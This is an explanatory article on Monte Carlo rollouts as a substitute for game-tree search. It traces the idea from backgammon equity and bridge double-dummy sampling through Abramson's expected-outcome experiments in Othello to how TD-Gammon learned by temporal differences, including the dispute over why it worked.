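# Monte-Carlo rollouts as a substitute for game-tree search, from backgammon and bridge to modern game AI

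## What is a rollout, and what does it replace?

A rollout estimates how good a position is by playing the game out from that position many times and averaging the results. Backgammon players did this by hand, with real dice, before they had programs to do it. Rollouts are a Monte Carlo method, which means they replace an exact sum with an average over random samples. Programmers have used them in backgammon, Othello and Go and, in a rather different form, in bridge. In each of these games, the rollout replaces an exact search through everything that could happen next, the approach that made computers strong at chess and draughts.

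### Game trees and perfect play

Exact search works on a game tree, where each node is a position, each branch is a legal move, and the nodes at the bottom are finished games. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) uses the common convention for scoring finished games: +1 if the first player won, 0 for a draw, and −1 if the first player lost. The values of all other positions follow from these scores.

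In a very small game tree, White is to move and can play A or B. Black then has three replies to either move, and the game ends. After A, two of Black's replies lose (+1 for White) and one wins (−1). After B, all three replies draw (0). A Black player who sees this will answer A with the winning reply, so A is worth −1 to White. B is worth 0, so White should play B, and the position is worth 0.

Minimax takes the highest value below each of White's nodes and the lowest below each of Black's. The value at the top of the tree is the minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001), a paper on a bridge program of that name, illustrates the procedure with a noughts-and-crosses position in which O has four moves and X has a winning answer to each. The position is a win for X, but an ordinary search has to refute all four of O's moves separately to establish that.

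Dice add a third kind of node, where nobody chooses. The value of such a chance node is the average of the values below it, weighted by their probabilities. Minimax with chance nodes goes by the name expectiminimax, and Cohen-Solal and Cazenave credit it to Donald Michie in 1966. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, write the value of a position s as a recursion:

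V(s) = the maximum over moves a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), if the first player is to move

V(s) = the minimum over moves a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), if the second player is to move

V(s) = the result, if the game is over

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that move a in position s leads to position s′, and the sum runs over every s′ that could follow. In a game without dice, each move leads to a single position, so the sum has one term and the formula reduces to plain minimax.

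In most large games nobody can compute V(s), because the tree is too big. Programs usually search a fixed number of moves ahead instead, then apply an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that scores a position without playing on. The evaluation function and the search depth limit how accurate the result can be, and in games with dice the depth is usually small.

### Backgammon and equity

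Rollouts first became a standard tool in backgammon. According to GNU Backgammon's *Rules of the Game*, part of the documentation of a free backgammon program, each player has fifteen pieces, called checkers, on a track of 24 narrow triangles, called points. The two players move in opposite directions, as far as a roll of two dice allows. A player cannot land on a point where the opponent has two or more checkers. If a player lands on a lone opposing checker, that checker is "hit" and has to start its journey again. Once all of a player's checkers have reached the last quarter of the track, the player may start taking them off the board, which is called bearing off. The first player to bear off all fifteen wins.

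A win is worth one, two or three points. If the loser has borne off at least one checker, the win counts one point. If the loser has borne off none, it is a gammon and counts two. If the loser also still has a checker in the winner's last quarter or waiting to re-enter after a hit, it is a backgammon and counts three. These points are multiplied by the stake, which is shown on a doubling cube. Before rolling, a player may propose to double the stake. The opponent can either give up the game at the old stake or accept. If the opponent accepts, only they may double next.

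A backgammon position's equity is the expected number of points from it. For play without the doubling cube, *Rollout Techniques* (Dahl, 1995), by the programmer of the backgammon program Jellyfish, defines equity as the average number of points one side wins when both sides play optimally. This "cubeless" equity always lies between −3 and +3. In a pure race, where the two sides' checkers have passed each other and no gammon is possible, a side that wins 75% of the time has an equity of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. The equities of two reasonable moves often differ by only about a hundredth of a point, so backgammon players also count in millipoints, or thousandths of a point.

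Dahl's definition of equity assumes optimal play, which means choosing the highest equity. He points out that exactly one set of equities fits this seemingly circular definition, as long as the chance of a game never ending is zero. He also gives a test for a perfect evaluation function, which is the only function that scores finished games correctly and gives the same value for each position with or without looking one roll ahead.

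### What a rollout measures

A policy is a rule that picks a move in any position. It may be a strong neural network, a crude formula or a random choice among the legal moves. The policy that picks the moves inside a rollout is called the base player. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) stress that the base player can work in any way and come from any source, because the method uses only its decisions.

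One trial starts from the position in question. The program rolls the dice, the base player moves for whichever side is on turn, and so on until the game ends and the program records the points won or lost. A rollout is the average over N such trials:

R(s) = (sum of the N results) / N

As N grows, this average settles on a definite number, which satisfies a recursion of its own. Write π(s) for the move the base player makes in position s. Then

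Vπ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′), or the result, if the game is over

In the formula for Vπ(s), the base player's choice replaces the maximum and the minimum. If the base player chooses at random, the formula also averages over its possible choices. So V(s) is what the position is worth between two perfect players, and Vπ(s) is what it is worth between two copies of the base player. A rollout estimates Vπ(s), although most people who run one want to know V(s).

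In the small tree, the rollout value can be far from the true value. Suppose the base player picks moves at random. After A, the three replies average (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, and after B they average 0. A random rollout therefore ranks A, the losing move, above B, and more trials would only make that ranking more certain. If the base player instead finds Black's winning reply nine times out of ten, A averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8. That is still 0.2 away from the true value, but it is well below B, so the rollout picks the right move even though its value for A is wrong.

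The total error of a rollout thus splits into two parts:

R(s) − V(s) = [R(s) − Vπ(s)] + [Vπ(s) − V(s)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which comes from chance and shrinks with more trials. The second is the systematic error, which comes from the base player's mistakes and doesn't depend on the number of trials.

Sampling error obeys a simple law: it falls with the square root of the number of trials. Dahl's example is a race that each side wins half the time, so that the true equity is 0 and every single game gives +1 or −1. After 100 games the typical error is 1/√100 = 0.1. To bring it down to 0.01 takes 10,000 games. GNU Backgammon's *Introduction to rollouts* compares the procedure to drawing balls from an enormous urn, in which every ball carries the result of one possible game. Its imagined draw of 100 balls yields 53 single wins, 31 single losses, 9 gammon wins, 6 gammon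 losses and one backgammon win. That is a net 31 points, an equity of +0.31, with a standard error of about 0.12. (The manual's own figure of +0.26 is what comes out if every win counts as one point.)

Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, used the program Snowie to run five rollouts of one position, with 36 trials each. The cubeless equities ranged from 0.446 to 0.595, enough to change the advice on whether to double. A rollout of 1,440 trials gave 0.532, with a 95% margin of error of 0.013.

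Zare also has a useful piece of bookkeeping for where the rest of the error comes from:

Final Equity = Initial Equity + Net Luck + Net Skill

The result of a game is the value of the starting position, plus the luck of the dice, plus whatever one side gained because the other made worse mistakes. Over many trials the luck averages out to zero, but the gain from mistakes does so only if the two sides' errors happen to balance. Zare calls the average over endless trials the "rollout limit", which is the position's value when the program plays both sides. GNU Backgammon's manual likewise warns that the program's games against itself may not be representative of perfect play.

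A truncated rollout stops each trial after a few moves and records the evaluation function's score for the position reached. This saves time and reduces the effect of luck on each trial, but it adds another source of systematic error, because that score may be wrong.

### What each method costs

Let B be the number of branches at each turn and D the number of turns. A full search has to examine on the order of B to the power D positions. Tesauro and Galperin compare this with choosing a move by rollouts, which takes N trials of D turns for each of B candidate moves. The computation for rollouts therefore grows as N × B × D, which is linear in D rather than exponential. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the same contrast as searching a tree versus searching a path.

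In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so there are roughly 400 branches per turn (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). Chess has 30 to 40. Searching three turns ahead in backgammon means examining 400³, or 64 million, positions, and a fourth turn raises the total to more than 25 billion. A game lasts about 50 to 60 turns, so about 25 remain from a typical middle position. A full tree of that depth would have around 10⁶⁵ branches at the bottom.

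The rollout starts after the dice have been rolled, with 20 candidate moves to compare. With 1,000 trials per move and 25 turns per trial, the base player makes 1,000 × 20 × 25 = 500,000 decisions. This figure understates the work if the base player scores every legal move before choosing one, because it then evaluates about 20 positions per decision, or 10 million in all. Even so, the rollout takes less computation than the three-turn search and reaches the end of the game. A thousand trials per move is also fairly low, since Tesauro and Galperin estimated that telling apart two moves whose values differ by a hundredth of a point takes 10,000 or more trials for each.

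Backgammon programs also look ahead, but they usually avoid searching the full tree. Dahl describes how Jellyfish uses its evaluation function to pick the best-scoring play for each possible roll, then averages the scores of the resulting positions. One roll of lookahead takes a little over 400 evaluations, and each further roll continues only from the plays already picked. Because the program's own choices replace the maximum and minimum, as they do in a rollout, deeper lookahead approaches the rollout value Vπ(s) rather than the value under perfect play.

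### Sampling dice, moves and hidden cards

In backgammon, the dice make trials differ even if the base player is entirely predictable. Chess, Othello and Go have no dice. Tesauro and Galperin note that when neither the game nor the base player involves chance, one trial is enough, because any others would repeat it move for move.

In such games, the base player has to behave randomly to produce a spread of results. Plaat describes two early attempts, by Abramson in Othello in 1990 and by Brügmann in Go on a small 9×9 board in 1993. Their programs played random moves to the end, scored each game as a win or a loss, and averaged the scores for each possible first move. Writers on Go usually call such a trial a playout or a simulation. This work later led to Monte-Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which moves to explore next. Choosing moves at random puts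 blunders into the trials, a distortion that random dice rolls don't cause because they are already part of the game.

Bridge calls for sampling for a different reason, which follows from its rules. Four players form two partnerships, and each player receives 13 of the 52 cards. Each deal begins with an auction. *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* (World Bridge Federation, 2017) defines a bid as an undertaking to win at least a stated number of tricks beyond six, either with a named suit as trumps or without trumps. The last bid becomes the contract. The partner who first named that suit (or no trumps) for the side that made the last bid becomes the declarer, and the two opponents are the defenders.

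The defender on the declarer's left plays the first card. The declarer's partner, the dummy, then lays all 13 cards face up on the table, and the declarer plays both hands. A trick consists of one card from each player. Everyone must follow the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins unless somebody has played a trump, in which case the highest trump wins. After 13 tricks, the declarer's side scores if it has fulfilled the contract and loses points to the defenders if it hasn't.

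In bridge, the uncertainty comes from hidden cards rather than dice, and a program need not pick its moves at random. When the dummy goes down, the declarer can see 27 cards, counting the one just led, and the remaining 25 can lie between the two defenders in 5,200,300 ways. A bridge program therefore deals the unseen cards at random many times, solves each deal "double dummy" (as if everyone could see all four hands), and averages the results. Such a trial doesn't need a base player, because an exact search can find the best play for both sides once the cards are known. The systematic error comes from assuming that everyone can see all the cards.

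## Why does random play say anything about good play?

Random trials are full of blunders, but Abramson and Korf argued in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (1987) that the average result of these trials still helps identify good moves. They defined a position's value as its average result under random play, which they called the expected outcome. Abramson's thesis, *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (1987), contains the full argument and most of the data. Abramson later presented the idea as a general model of evaluation functions in a journal paper, *Expected-outcome* (1990).

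### What an evaluation function measures

Programs had used evaluation functions since the 1950s, but nobody had said exactly what the scores meant. Abramson and Korf found textbooks describing the score as a position's "worth", "merit", "strength", "quality" or "promise". The best-known chess formula counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A lead of three on this scale is presumably good, but the formula doesn't define what that lead predicts about the result.

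Random play would tell us something about good play if its score estimated the minimax value, but this can't be checked where evaluation functions are needed, because checking it requires searching to the end of the game. Matches between programs don't settle the question either, because the results also depend on how far each program searches and how it combines the scores.

Even where the true values are known, counting how many moves a function classifies correctly can mislead. Abramson gives an example with ten moves, eight of which win. One function classifies nine of the ten correctly but scores a losing move highest, and so plays it. Another classifies four of the winning moves as losses but still plays a winning move.

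Expected outcome is at least a definite number, which anyone can estimate by playing random games. For a position G it is

EO(G) = Σ V(leaf) × P(leaf)

where the sum runs over all the finished games that could follow, V is the result of each and P is the probability that random play reaches it. In the notation used earlier, this is Vπ(G) for a base player that chooses uniformly among the legal moves.

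Random play usually reaches some leaves more often than others, because the probability of reaching a leaf is 1 divided by the product of the numbers of legal moves at each position along the way. Suppose a position offers two moves. The first leads to one leaf, which is a loss, and the second leads to a choice between two leaves, which are both wins. Two-thirds of the leaves are wins, but random play takes each first move half the time, so the expected outcome is one-half. A program doesn't have to calculate these probabilities, because playing random moves produces leaves at the right frequencies.

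Abramson and Korf gave two reasons for expecting this number to be useful. A program applies its evaluation function at the edge of its search, where it has no information about what comes next, so they thought random play was the only practical assumption. They also appealed to the common belief that any player, even a random one, should win more easily from a strong position than a weak one. They accepted that only experiments could show how far this was true.

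### Small games searched completely

The first experiment used games small enough to compute every expected outcome exactly: ordinary noughts and crosses, 4×4 Othello, and late positions from 4×4 noughts and crosses and 6×6 Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

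The competitors were two published formulas. In noughts and crosses, the formula counted the lines still open to each player. In Othello, it gave each square a fixed weight. Corners got a large bonus because nobody can recapture them, and squares next to an empty corner got a penalty. A player using either formula picked the move with the best score, without looking further ahead.

Expected outcome made roughly one-sixth as many errors as the standard formula in noughts and crosses, and about one-third as many in Othello. In the complete 3×3 game, for example, a mistake was possible at 35,859 decisions. The standard formula, which counts lines, got 4,384 of them wrong, and expected outcome got 676 wrong. The advantage was smaller in the complete 4×4 Othello game, where expected outcome made 1,632 errors and the standard formula made 3,396.

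Abramson found that choosing moves by expected outcome was correct on average 98.6% of the time in noughts and crosses and 83.4% in Othello, counting only decisions where a mistake was possible. The values were exact, so there was no sampling error and the mistakes, about one in six decisions in Othello, were all systematic. All the functions also got worse towards the end of the game. For expected outcome, Abramson argues that this is because an average over only a few leaves is a poor guide.

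None of this was a practical way to play, because computing the exact expected outcome requires searching the whole tree, and a program that can do that can play perfectly.

### Sampling the full game of Othello

The second experiment used the full 8×8 board, where the program had to estimate expected outcomes from random games. It played 16 random games for each candidate move, then continued to 32, 64 and so on until two successive estimates were close enough or it reached 1,024. It beat the weighted-squares formula by 48 games to 2, and by 1,973 discs to 894. Abramson and Korf put the difference at about 200 rating points, or one class of tournament player.

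The number of trials mattered a great deal. Abramson also tested a faster sampler that stopped at 256 random games. Over four 100-game matches, it won 189, lost 191 and drew 20. Both samplers estimated the same quantity, so they had the same systematic error, and the stronger one gained by reducing the sampling error. For a win rate near one-half, the standard error is about 3 percentage points after 256 games and 1.6 after 1,024.

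To achieve this improvement, the stronger sampler often took as much as an hour per move, whereas its opponent never needed more than two seconds. Abramson and Korf acknowledge this, and also that the opponent was weak and neither side looked ahead. They call the results "woefully inadequate" as a demonstration of the world's best Othello evaluator. Rosenbloom's program IAGO, which played at world-championship level, also considered how many moves each side had and which discs were safe from capture, but Abramson thought it too complex an opponent for an early test. An opponent with an hour per move could have searched well ahead, so the match doesn't show that random games were the best use of the time.

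### From samples to a formula

To avoid this cost during play, the third experiment used the sampler to prepare an evaluation function in advance. Abramson generated 5,000 Othello positions by making random moves and had the sampler estimate the expected outcome of each. The new function was to have the same form as the weighted-squares formula:

V = C₁F₁ + C₂F₂ + … + C₁₀F₁₀

Each F is the number of Black's discs minus the number of White's on one class of squares, such as the corners, and each C is the weight of that class. Linear regression then found the weights that minimised the sum of the squared differences between V and the sampler's estimates. With the weights fixed, the formula took almost no time to compute.

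Abramson played two sets of learned weights against two sets chosen by experts. Each pairing consisted of 400 games, 100 at each lookahead from zero to three moves. The four functions were practically equal, within 35 rating points of each other. A fifth function, learned from the average margin in discs instead of the share of wins, did better, with 996 wins, 573 losses and 31 draws. The choice of square classes alone could not explain these results, because formulas with random weights for the same classes lost heavily to all four original functions.

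So the regression matched the experts' weights, although it still relied on the experts to choose the features. A similar experiment in chess suggests that it also inherited the flaws of random play. The learned values there were 4.8 for a rook, 2.5 for a knight, 3.3 for a bishop and 9.6 for a queen, all close to the usual ones, but a pawn came out at 4.0, more than a knight. Abramson suspected that the pawn's value included the value of the queen it might become. When he removed pawns that reached the far side instead of promoting them, the pawn became the least valuable piece, though the values of the other pieces also shifted.

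### When random play chooses the wrong move

Suppose White can play A or B. Black then has three replies, and White has three final moves after each. In the table, each group of three letters shows the results of White's final moves after one of Black's replies, with W for a White win and L for a loss.

| White's move | After Black's three replies | Random play | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | WWW, WWW, LLL | 6/9 wins | Loss |
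| B | WLL, WLL, WLL | 3/9 wins | Win |

After A, a competent Black chooses the reply that leads to LLL, and White loses whatever happens next. After B, White can win against any reply by choosing the one winning move. In random play, Black usually misses the refutation after A, and White usually misses the winning move after B.

As in the smaller tree discussed earlier, more trials make a random rollout less likely to choose B, the right move, because it chooses B only through sampling error. With one trial per move and a coin toss to settle ties, it chooses B one time in three. With ten trials per move, it does so about 6% of the time, and with a hundred, less than once in a million.

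### What the claim of optimal decisions assumes

This seems to contradict a claim in the paper by Abramson and Korf, who say that expected outcome makes optimal decisions on trees with uniform branching and depth. Both moves in the example lead to trees with three branches at every node and the same depth. (A third move identical to B would make the first choice uniform as well.)

Abramson's thesis gives the explanation, but it assumes much more than a uniform tree shape. The leaves must be independent random draws, and each candidate move has its own probability p that a leaf below it is a win. The result holds in the limit as the trees become infinitely deep.

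Take trees with three branches in which White moves last. A position with three final moves is lost for White only if all three leaves are losses, so White wins it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. One turn earlier, Black chooses among three such positions, and White is sure to win only if all three are winning. Two turns from the end, White's probability of winning with perfect play is therefore

g(p) = [1 − (1 − p)³]³

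If p is 2/3, this gives about 0.893. Applying the formula again for each further pair of turns gives 0.996 at four turns and, at six, a probability only about one in seven million short of 1. If p is below roughly 0.318, repeating the calculation brings the probability towards zero. Abramson takes the general result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. With b branches and White moving last, the threshold is 1 − x, where x is the solution of xᵇ + x − 1 = 0 between 0 and 1.

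In a very deep tree of this kind, p almost completely determines who wins with perfect play. Expected outcome estimates p, because random play is equally likely to reach any leaf of a uniform tree. The move with the highest expected outcome therefore wins if any move does, except possibly when p is exactly at the threshold.

The counterexample's tree has the right shape, but its losses are not scattered at random, because all three of A's losing leaves follow the same reply. With independent leaves and p = 2/3, perfect play would win a tree of that size 89% of the time, and A is one of the exceptions. Such exceptions become very rare as the tree gets deeper. B's win rate of 1/3 is also just above the threshold, so in a deep enough random tree both moves would win, and choosing A would not be a mistake.

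Even in random trees, the result fails if the moves don't differ in p. Abramson considers a game in which two players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed letters into strips and keeping one strip. The letter on the last remaining square decides the winner. In the "fair" version, p is the same for every move and lies exactly at the threshold. Some moves win and others lose, but their expected outcomes are nearly the same. In preliminary experiments, choosing moves by expected outcome worked badly in this game, and the results got worse as the trees grew.

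In real games, leaf values aren't independent either. Abramson points out that positions one move apart tend to have closely related values, because a single move changes little. He uses the optimality result as a reason to try expected outcome in real games, but doesn't claim that the result holds there.

### Games where random play gives the right answer

Althöfer (2011) calls a game "Monte Carlo perfect" if, in every position, choosing the move with the best average result over random games converges to perfect play as the number of random games grows. Go, Hex and Amazons don't have this property. Althöfer proved that it holds for a class of games in which a coin toss before each move decides who plays next.

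In ordinary Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The game becomes easy to evaluate if a coin toss decides who moves each turn. Peres, Schramm and colleagues showed in *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games* that a position in this version is worth exactly the same under perfect play as under random play.

Their proof uses a copying argument. If one player has an optimal strategy, the other can use the same one. Both then want the same cell at every turn, and a coin toss decides who gets it, so each player has a one-half chance of getting each cell. Random play gives the same distribution of finished boards, so either player can guarantee at least the random-play average. Rollouts therefore have no systematic error here, and more trials lead to better moves. Good moves still matter, because a player who chooses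 badly against a perfect opponent does worse than the average.

A rollout can also be useful when its values are wrong, as long as it ranks the moves correctly. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017) studied this in single-player problems in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. In one example, the player walks along a corridor towards square N and loses one point per step. From square s, the best route loses N − s points, while random steps lose (N − s)(N + s + 1) on average. If N is 10, random walking loses an average of 38 points from square 8 and 20 from square 9, instead of 2 and 1. The estimated losses are about twenty times too large, but square 9 still ranks above square 8.

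James and colleagues argue that random rollouts preserve the order of moves when values change gradually between neighbouring states. In their experiments on a 10×10 grid, rollouts led to fewer correct moves when the researchers allowed sharper changes. They also discuss "trap states", where two neighbouring positions have very different values. The LLL reply in the counterexample is a trap because its neighbours are two replies that let White win.

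Abramson suggested making the trials less random. A program could fit an evaluation function to random games, use it to make the better moves more likely in the next round of trials, fit a new function to those results, and repeat. The backgammon program TD-Gammon later learned from games in which its own evaluation chose the moves. In the counterexample, even a little skill makes B score higher than A. If White takes any immediate win and Black still plays at random, White wins every trial after B but still only two-thirds of those after A.

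## How did TD-Gammon learn to judge a position?

Abramson's sampler had to play many random games from each Othello position before the regression could use it. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned from one game per position. It started by playing at random and eventually played nearly as well as the world's best players. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a learning method named by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that adjusts each estimate towards the next.

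### What the network computes

TD-Gammon's evaluation function is a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest version, the inputs give only the number of checkers at each location. Pollack and Blair (1998) copied this layout for their own experiment and describe it in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. The 196 inputs consist of four for each player's checkers on each of the 24 points, and two more per player for checkers that are waiting to re-enter or have left the board.

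The inputs feed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, usually with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The output units do the same with the values of the hidden units. Without the squeezing, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum of its inputs, much like Abramson's Othello formula. The squeezing lets the value of one feature depend on the rest of the board. Tesauro's example is a player's own 7 point, which is useful for blocking while several checkers still have to come home but becomes a liability once the others are all home.

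TD-Gammon has four outputs, which estimate the probabilities that White wins a single game, White wins a gammon, Black wins a single game and Black wins a gammon. (Tesauro left out the triple-value backgammon because it is so rare.) White's equity is then

E = P(White single) + 2 P(White gammon) − P(Black single) − 2 P(Black gammon)

If the outputs are 0.45, 0.15, 0.32 and 0.08, White's equity is 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.32 − 0.16 = +0.27.

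To choose a move, the program scores the position after each legal play of the roll and picks the best one for the player whose turn it is. Training did not include the doubling cube. Tesauro later added a formula from the 1970s to turn the network's estimates into doubling decisions.

### One step of learning

During training, the network plays both sides of a game from the opening position to the end. After each move, the program changes the weights by

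wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) [∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇Y₁]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t counts the positions in the game so far.
- wₜ is the list of all the weights at step t.
- Yₜ is the output for position t. The formula covers one output, and the program adds up the changes from all four.
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of each change.
- ∇Yₜ is the gradient, which lists how much the output for position t would change per unit of change in each weight.
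- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the latest error also corrects the estimates for earlier positions.

When the game ends, there is no next estimate, so the actual result z replaces Yₜ₊₁. For the output "White wins a single game", z is 1 if that happened and 0 otherwise.

As an example, take the weight that links one hidden unit to this output. In the second position of a game, the hidden unit has the value 0.8 and the output is 0.60. For the function σ, the gradient is Y(1 − Y) times the hidden unit's value, or 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.192. Black then rolls badly, and the output for the third position is 0.70. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0, the weight changes by

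0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) × 0.192 = 0.00192

The weight goes up slightly, so the network will rate the second position a little higher next time. Now suppose λ is 0.5 and the gradient for the first position was 0.1. The bracket becomes 0.192 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.242, and the weight changes by 0.00242. The program makes a similar change to every other weight.

### How the learning relates to a rollout

With λ = 1, the formula amounts to learning from final results. The errors that affect a given position k add up to

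(Yₖ₊₁ − Yₖ) + (Yₖ₊₂ − Yₖ₊₁) + … + (z − last estimate) = z − Yₖ

All the estimates in between cancel, so if the weights barely change during the game, the total correction pulls Yₖ towards z, the result of a single trial from that position. A rollout would average many such results for one position, whereas training uses one result each time a position comes up and averages through the weights, which similar positions share.

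With λ = 0, the target is the estimate for the next position, as in a rollout with one trial truncated after one move. This target has much less sampling error than the final result. If White wins 60% of the games from a position, the final result is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. If the next estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, its standard deviation is 0.1. The average of about 24 final results would have the same standard deviation. But if the network rates all the possible next positions 0.05 too high, the target is also 0.05 too high, however many games the program plays.

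This systematic error can shrink during training, because the last estimate in every game is corrected toward the actual result. As the estimates near the end improve, they become better targets for the positions before them. Tesauro found that small values of λ all worked about equally well and that large ones made the play worse. He later set λ to zero, which also saved computation.

With λ = 0, the average change to an estimate is zero once the estimate equals the average of the estimates one roll later. A network that met this condition in every position would pass Dahl's test for a perfect evaluation function, but several thousand weights can't exactly fit all of backgammon's more than 10²⁰ positions.

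With learning, most of the computation happens before the game. On the earlier figures, a rollout of 1,000 trials takes about 500,000 evaluations for one position. Training on 200,000 games of 55 turns takes roughly 220 million evaluations, the same as about 440 such rollouts. The true figure is higher because the first games, between players moving at random, could last for thousands of turns. After training, the network estimates the value of any position in a single evaluation.

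That estimate was often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the network could still choose between moves that differed by a hundredth. Tesauro explains that the candidate positions all come from the same position and are very similar, so the network's errors on them are similar too. If two plays are worth +0.20 and +0.17, and the network scores them +0.32 and +0.29, it still picks the better one.

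### From the raw board to master play

Tesauro's first networks started with no knowledge of backgammon beyond the rules. In the first few thousand games they learned to hit opposing checkers, avoid leaving their own exposed and occupy new points. A simple weighted sum of the inputs can represent all these habits, and they were enough to play better than a typical human beginner. The networks learned judgements that depend on the rest of the board only after tens of thousands of games.

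The best of these networks had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and used features that Tesauro designed by hand. *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies* (Boyan, 1992) independently confirmed that the method worked in backgammon. One of Boyan's networks came second at that year's Computer Games Olympiad.

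Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs, including the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. The result, TD-Gammon 1.0, had 80 hidden units and was stronger than any earlier program. So the versions that became famous were not entirely self-taught, although they learned from their own games how much weight to give each feature.

Version 2.0 also searched the opponent's possible rolls and replies before choosing a play (Tesauro's "2-ply" search), and version 2.1 had trained on 1.5 million games. By 1998, version 3.1 had 160 hidden units, had trained on more than six million games, and extended the search to its own next move ("3-ply").

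Each version played a short series against strong humans. The table gives the results from the program's side.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Smallest plausible 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | ±0.27 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey and other top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | ±0.32 |
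| 2.1 (1993) | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | ±0.31 |
| 3.1 (1998) | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | ±0.20 |

The last column assumes that every game was worth one point and that the two sides were about equal, which gives a standard error of 1/√N after N games. Gammons and doubling make the real margins wider. In the 1998 series, TD-Gammon lost 32 points, four times its final deficit, in a single game where it doubled and then lost a gammon.

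Even with the narrow margins, all four results are consistent with the program being as good as its opponents, or considerably worse than the score suggests. The improvement from −0.25 to −0.03 could also easily be luck. Measuring a difference to within 0.05 points per game would take more than 1,500 games on the same generous assumption.

An earlier program's win had already shown that a short backgammon match can be misleading. In 1979 the program BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1, as its programmer, Hans Berliner, recounts in *Backgammon AI*. Boyan calls the program very lucky, and Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that it would have lost about 0.3 points per game against human experts.

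The case for TD-Gammon's strength therefore depends more on how it played than on its scores. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 was 0.2 to 0.25 points per game worse than world-class players, and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best. Woolsey studied dozens of its games and checked the difficult moves with rollouts. He thought its positional judgement was "far better than mine", but found technical mistakes in simpler positions that a person could calculate. Based on rollouts of the 1998 games, TD-Gammon's checker-play errors lost it an estimated 0.05 points per game, compared with 0.18 for Davis, who won the series.

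### The dispute about why it worked

Learning by self-play had produced mostly disappointing results since the 1950s, so TD-Gammon's success needed an explanation. Pollack and Blair doubted that the learning rule was the main cause. They tested this by using hill-climbing, a much cruder method, to train a similar network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights.

All the weights started at zero. In each round, the program made a challenger by adding small random changes to the current champion's weights, then played the two against each other. It played the games in pairs, with the same dice and the sides reversed, which removed some of the luck. At first, the challenger had to win three games out of four. If it did, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's, because replacing the champion outright would often have promoted a weak player that had been lucky.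 The required score later rose to five out of six, and then to seven out of eight.

After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best network Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%. At first, only one of ten further runs produced a competitive player. After they tied the stricter requirements to the challengers' success rate, all ten did.

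They concluded that temporal-difference learning had given "some advantage" but was not essential. They gave more of the credit to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to the nature of backgammon. In an earlier paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, they had written that the success was "not due to" the learning method. In 1998 they softened this to "not principally due to".

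Pollack and Blair's argument assumed that their player was about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks, which had never played Pubeval. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, tested each network against Pubeval over 10,000 games. The networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. The 20-unit network had almost the same design as Pollack and Blair's, which had won 40–45%. Tesauro calculated that this difference was worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average tournament player and a world-class one.

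Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and got no further than 41%. The weights were still very small when progress stopped. With small weights the squeezing function is almost a straight line, so the network computes little more than a weighted sum. Pubeval also uses weighted sums. Tesauro suggested, as a working hypothesis, that hill-climbing had failed to find anything beyond weighted sums.

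Tesauro's figures settle how strong the players were, and they undermine the claim that the learning rule mattered little. But a method that used only wins and losses, without estimating any position's probable result, still went from losing every game to winning 40% of them. Evolution could do better with a different technique, genetic programming. *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports that a program evolved this way won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

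### What the dice contribute

Both sides in the dispute agreed that backgammon suits self-play unusually well, and dice are a large part of the reason. In a game without chance, two copies of the same program can keep playing much the same game and never learn to handle other positions well. Tesauro notes that earlier researchers had met this problem in draughts and Go. Dice force the players into varied positions, whichever moves they prefer. Dice also help games finish even when the moves are random, and the network needs a final result to learn from.

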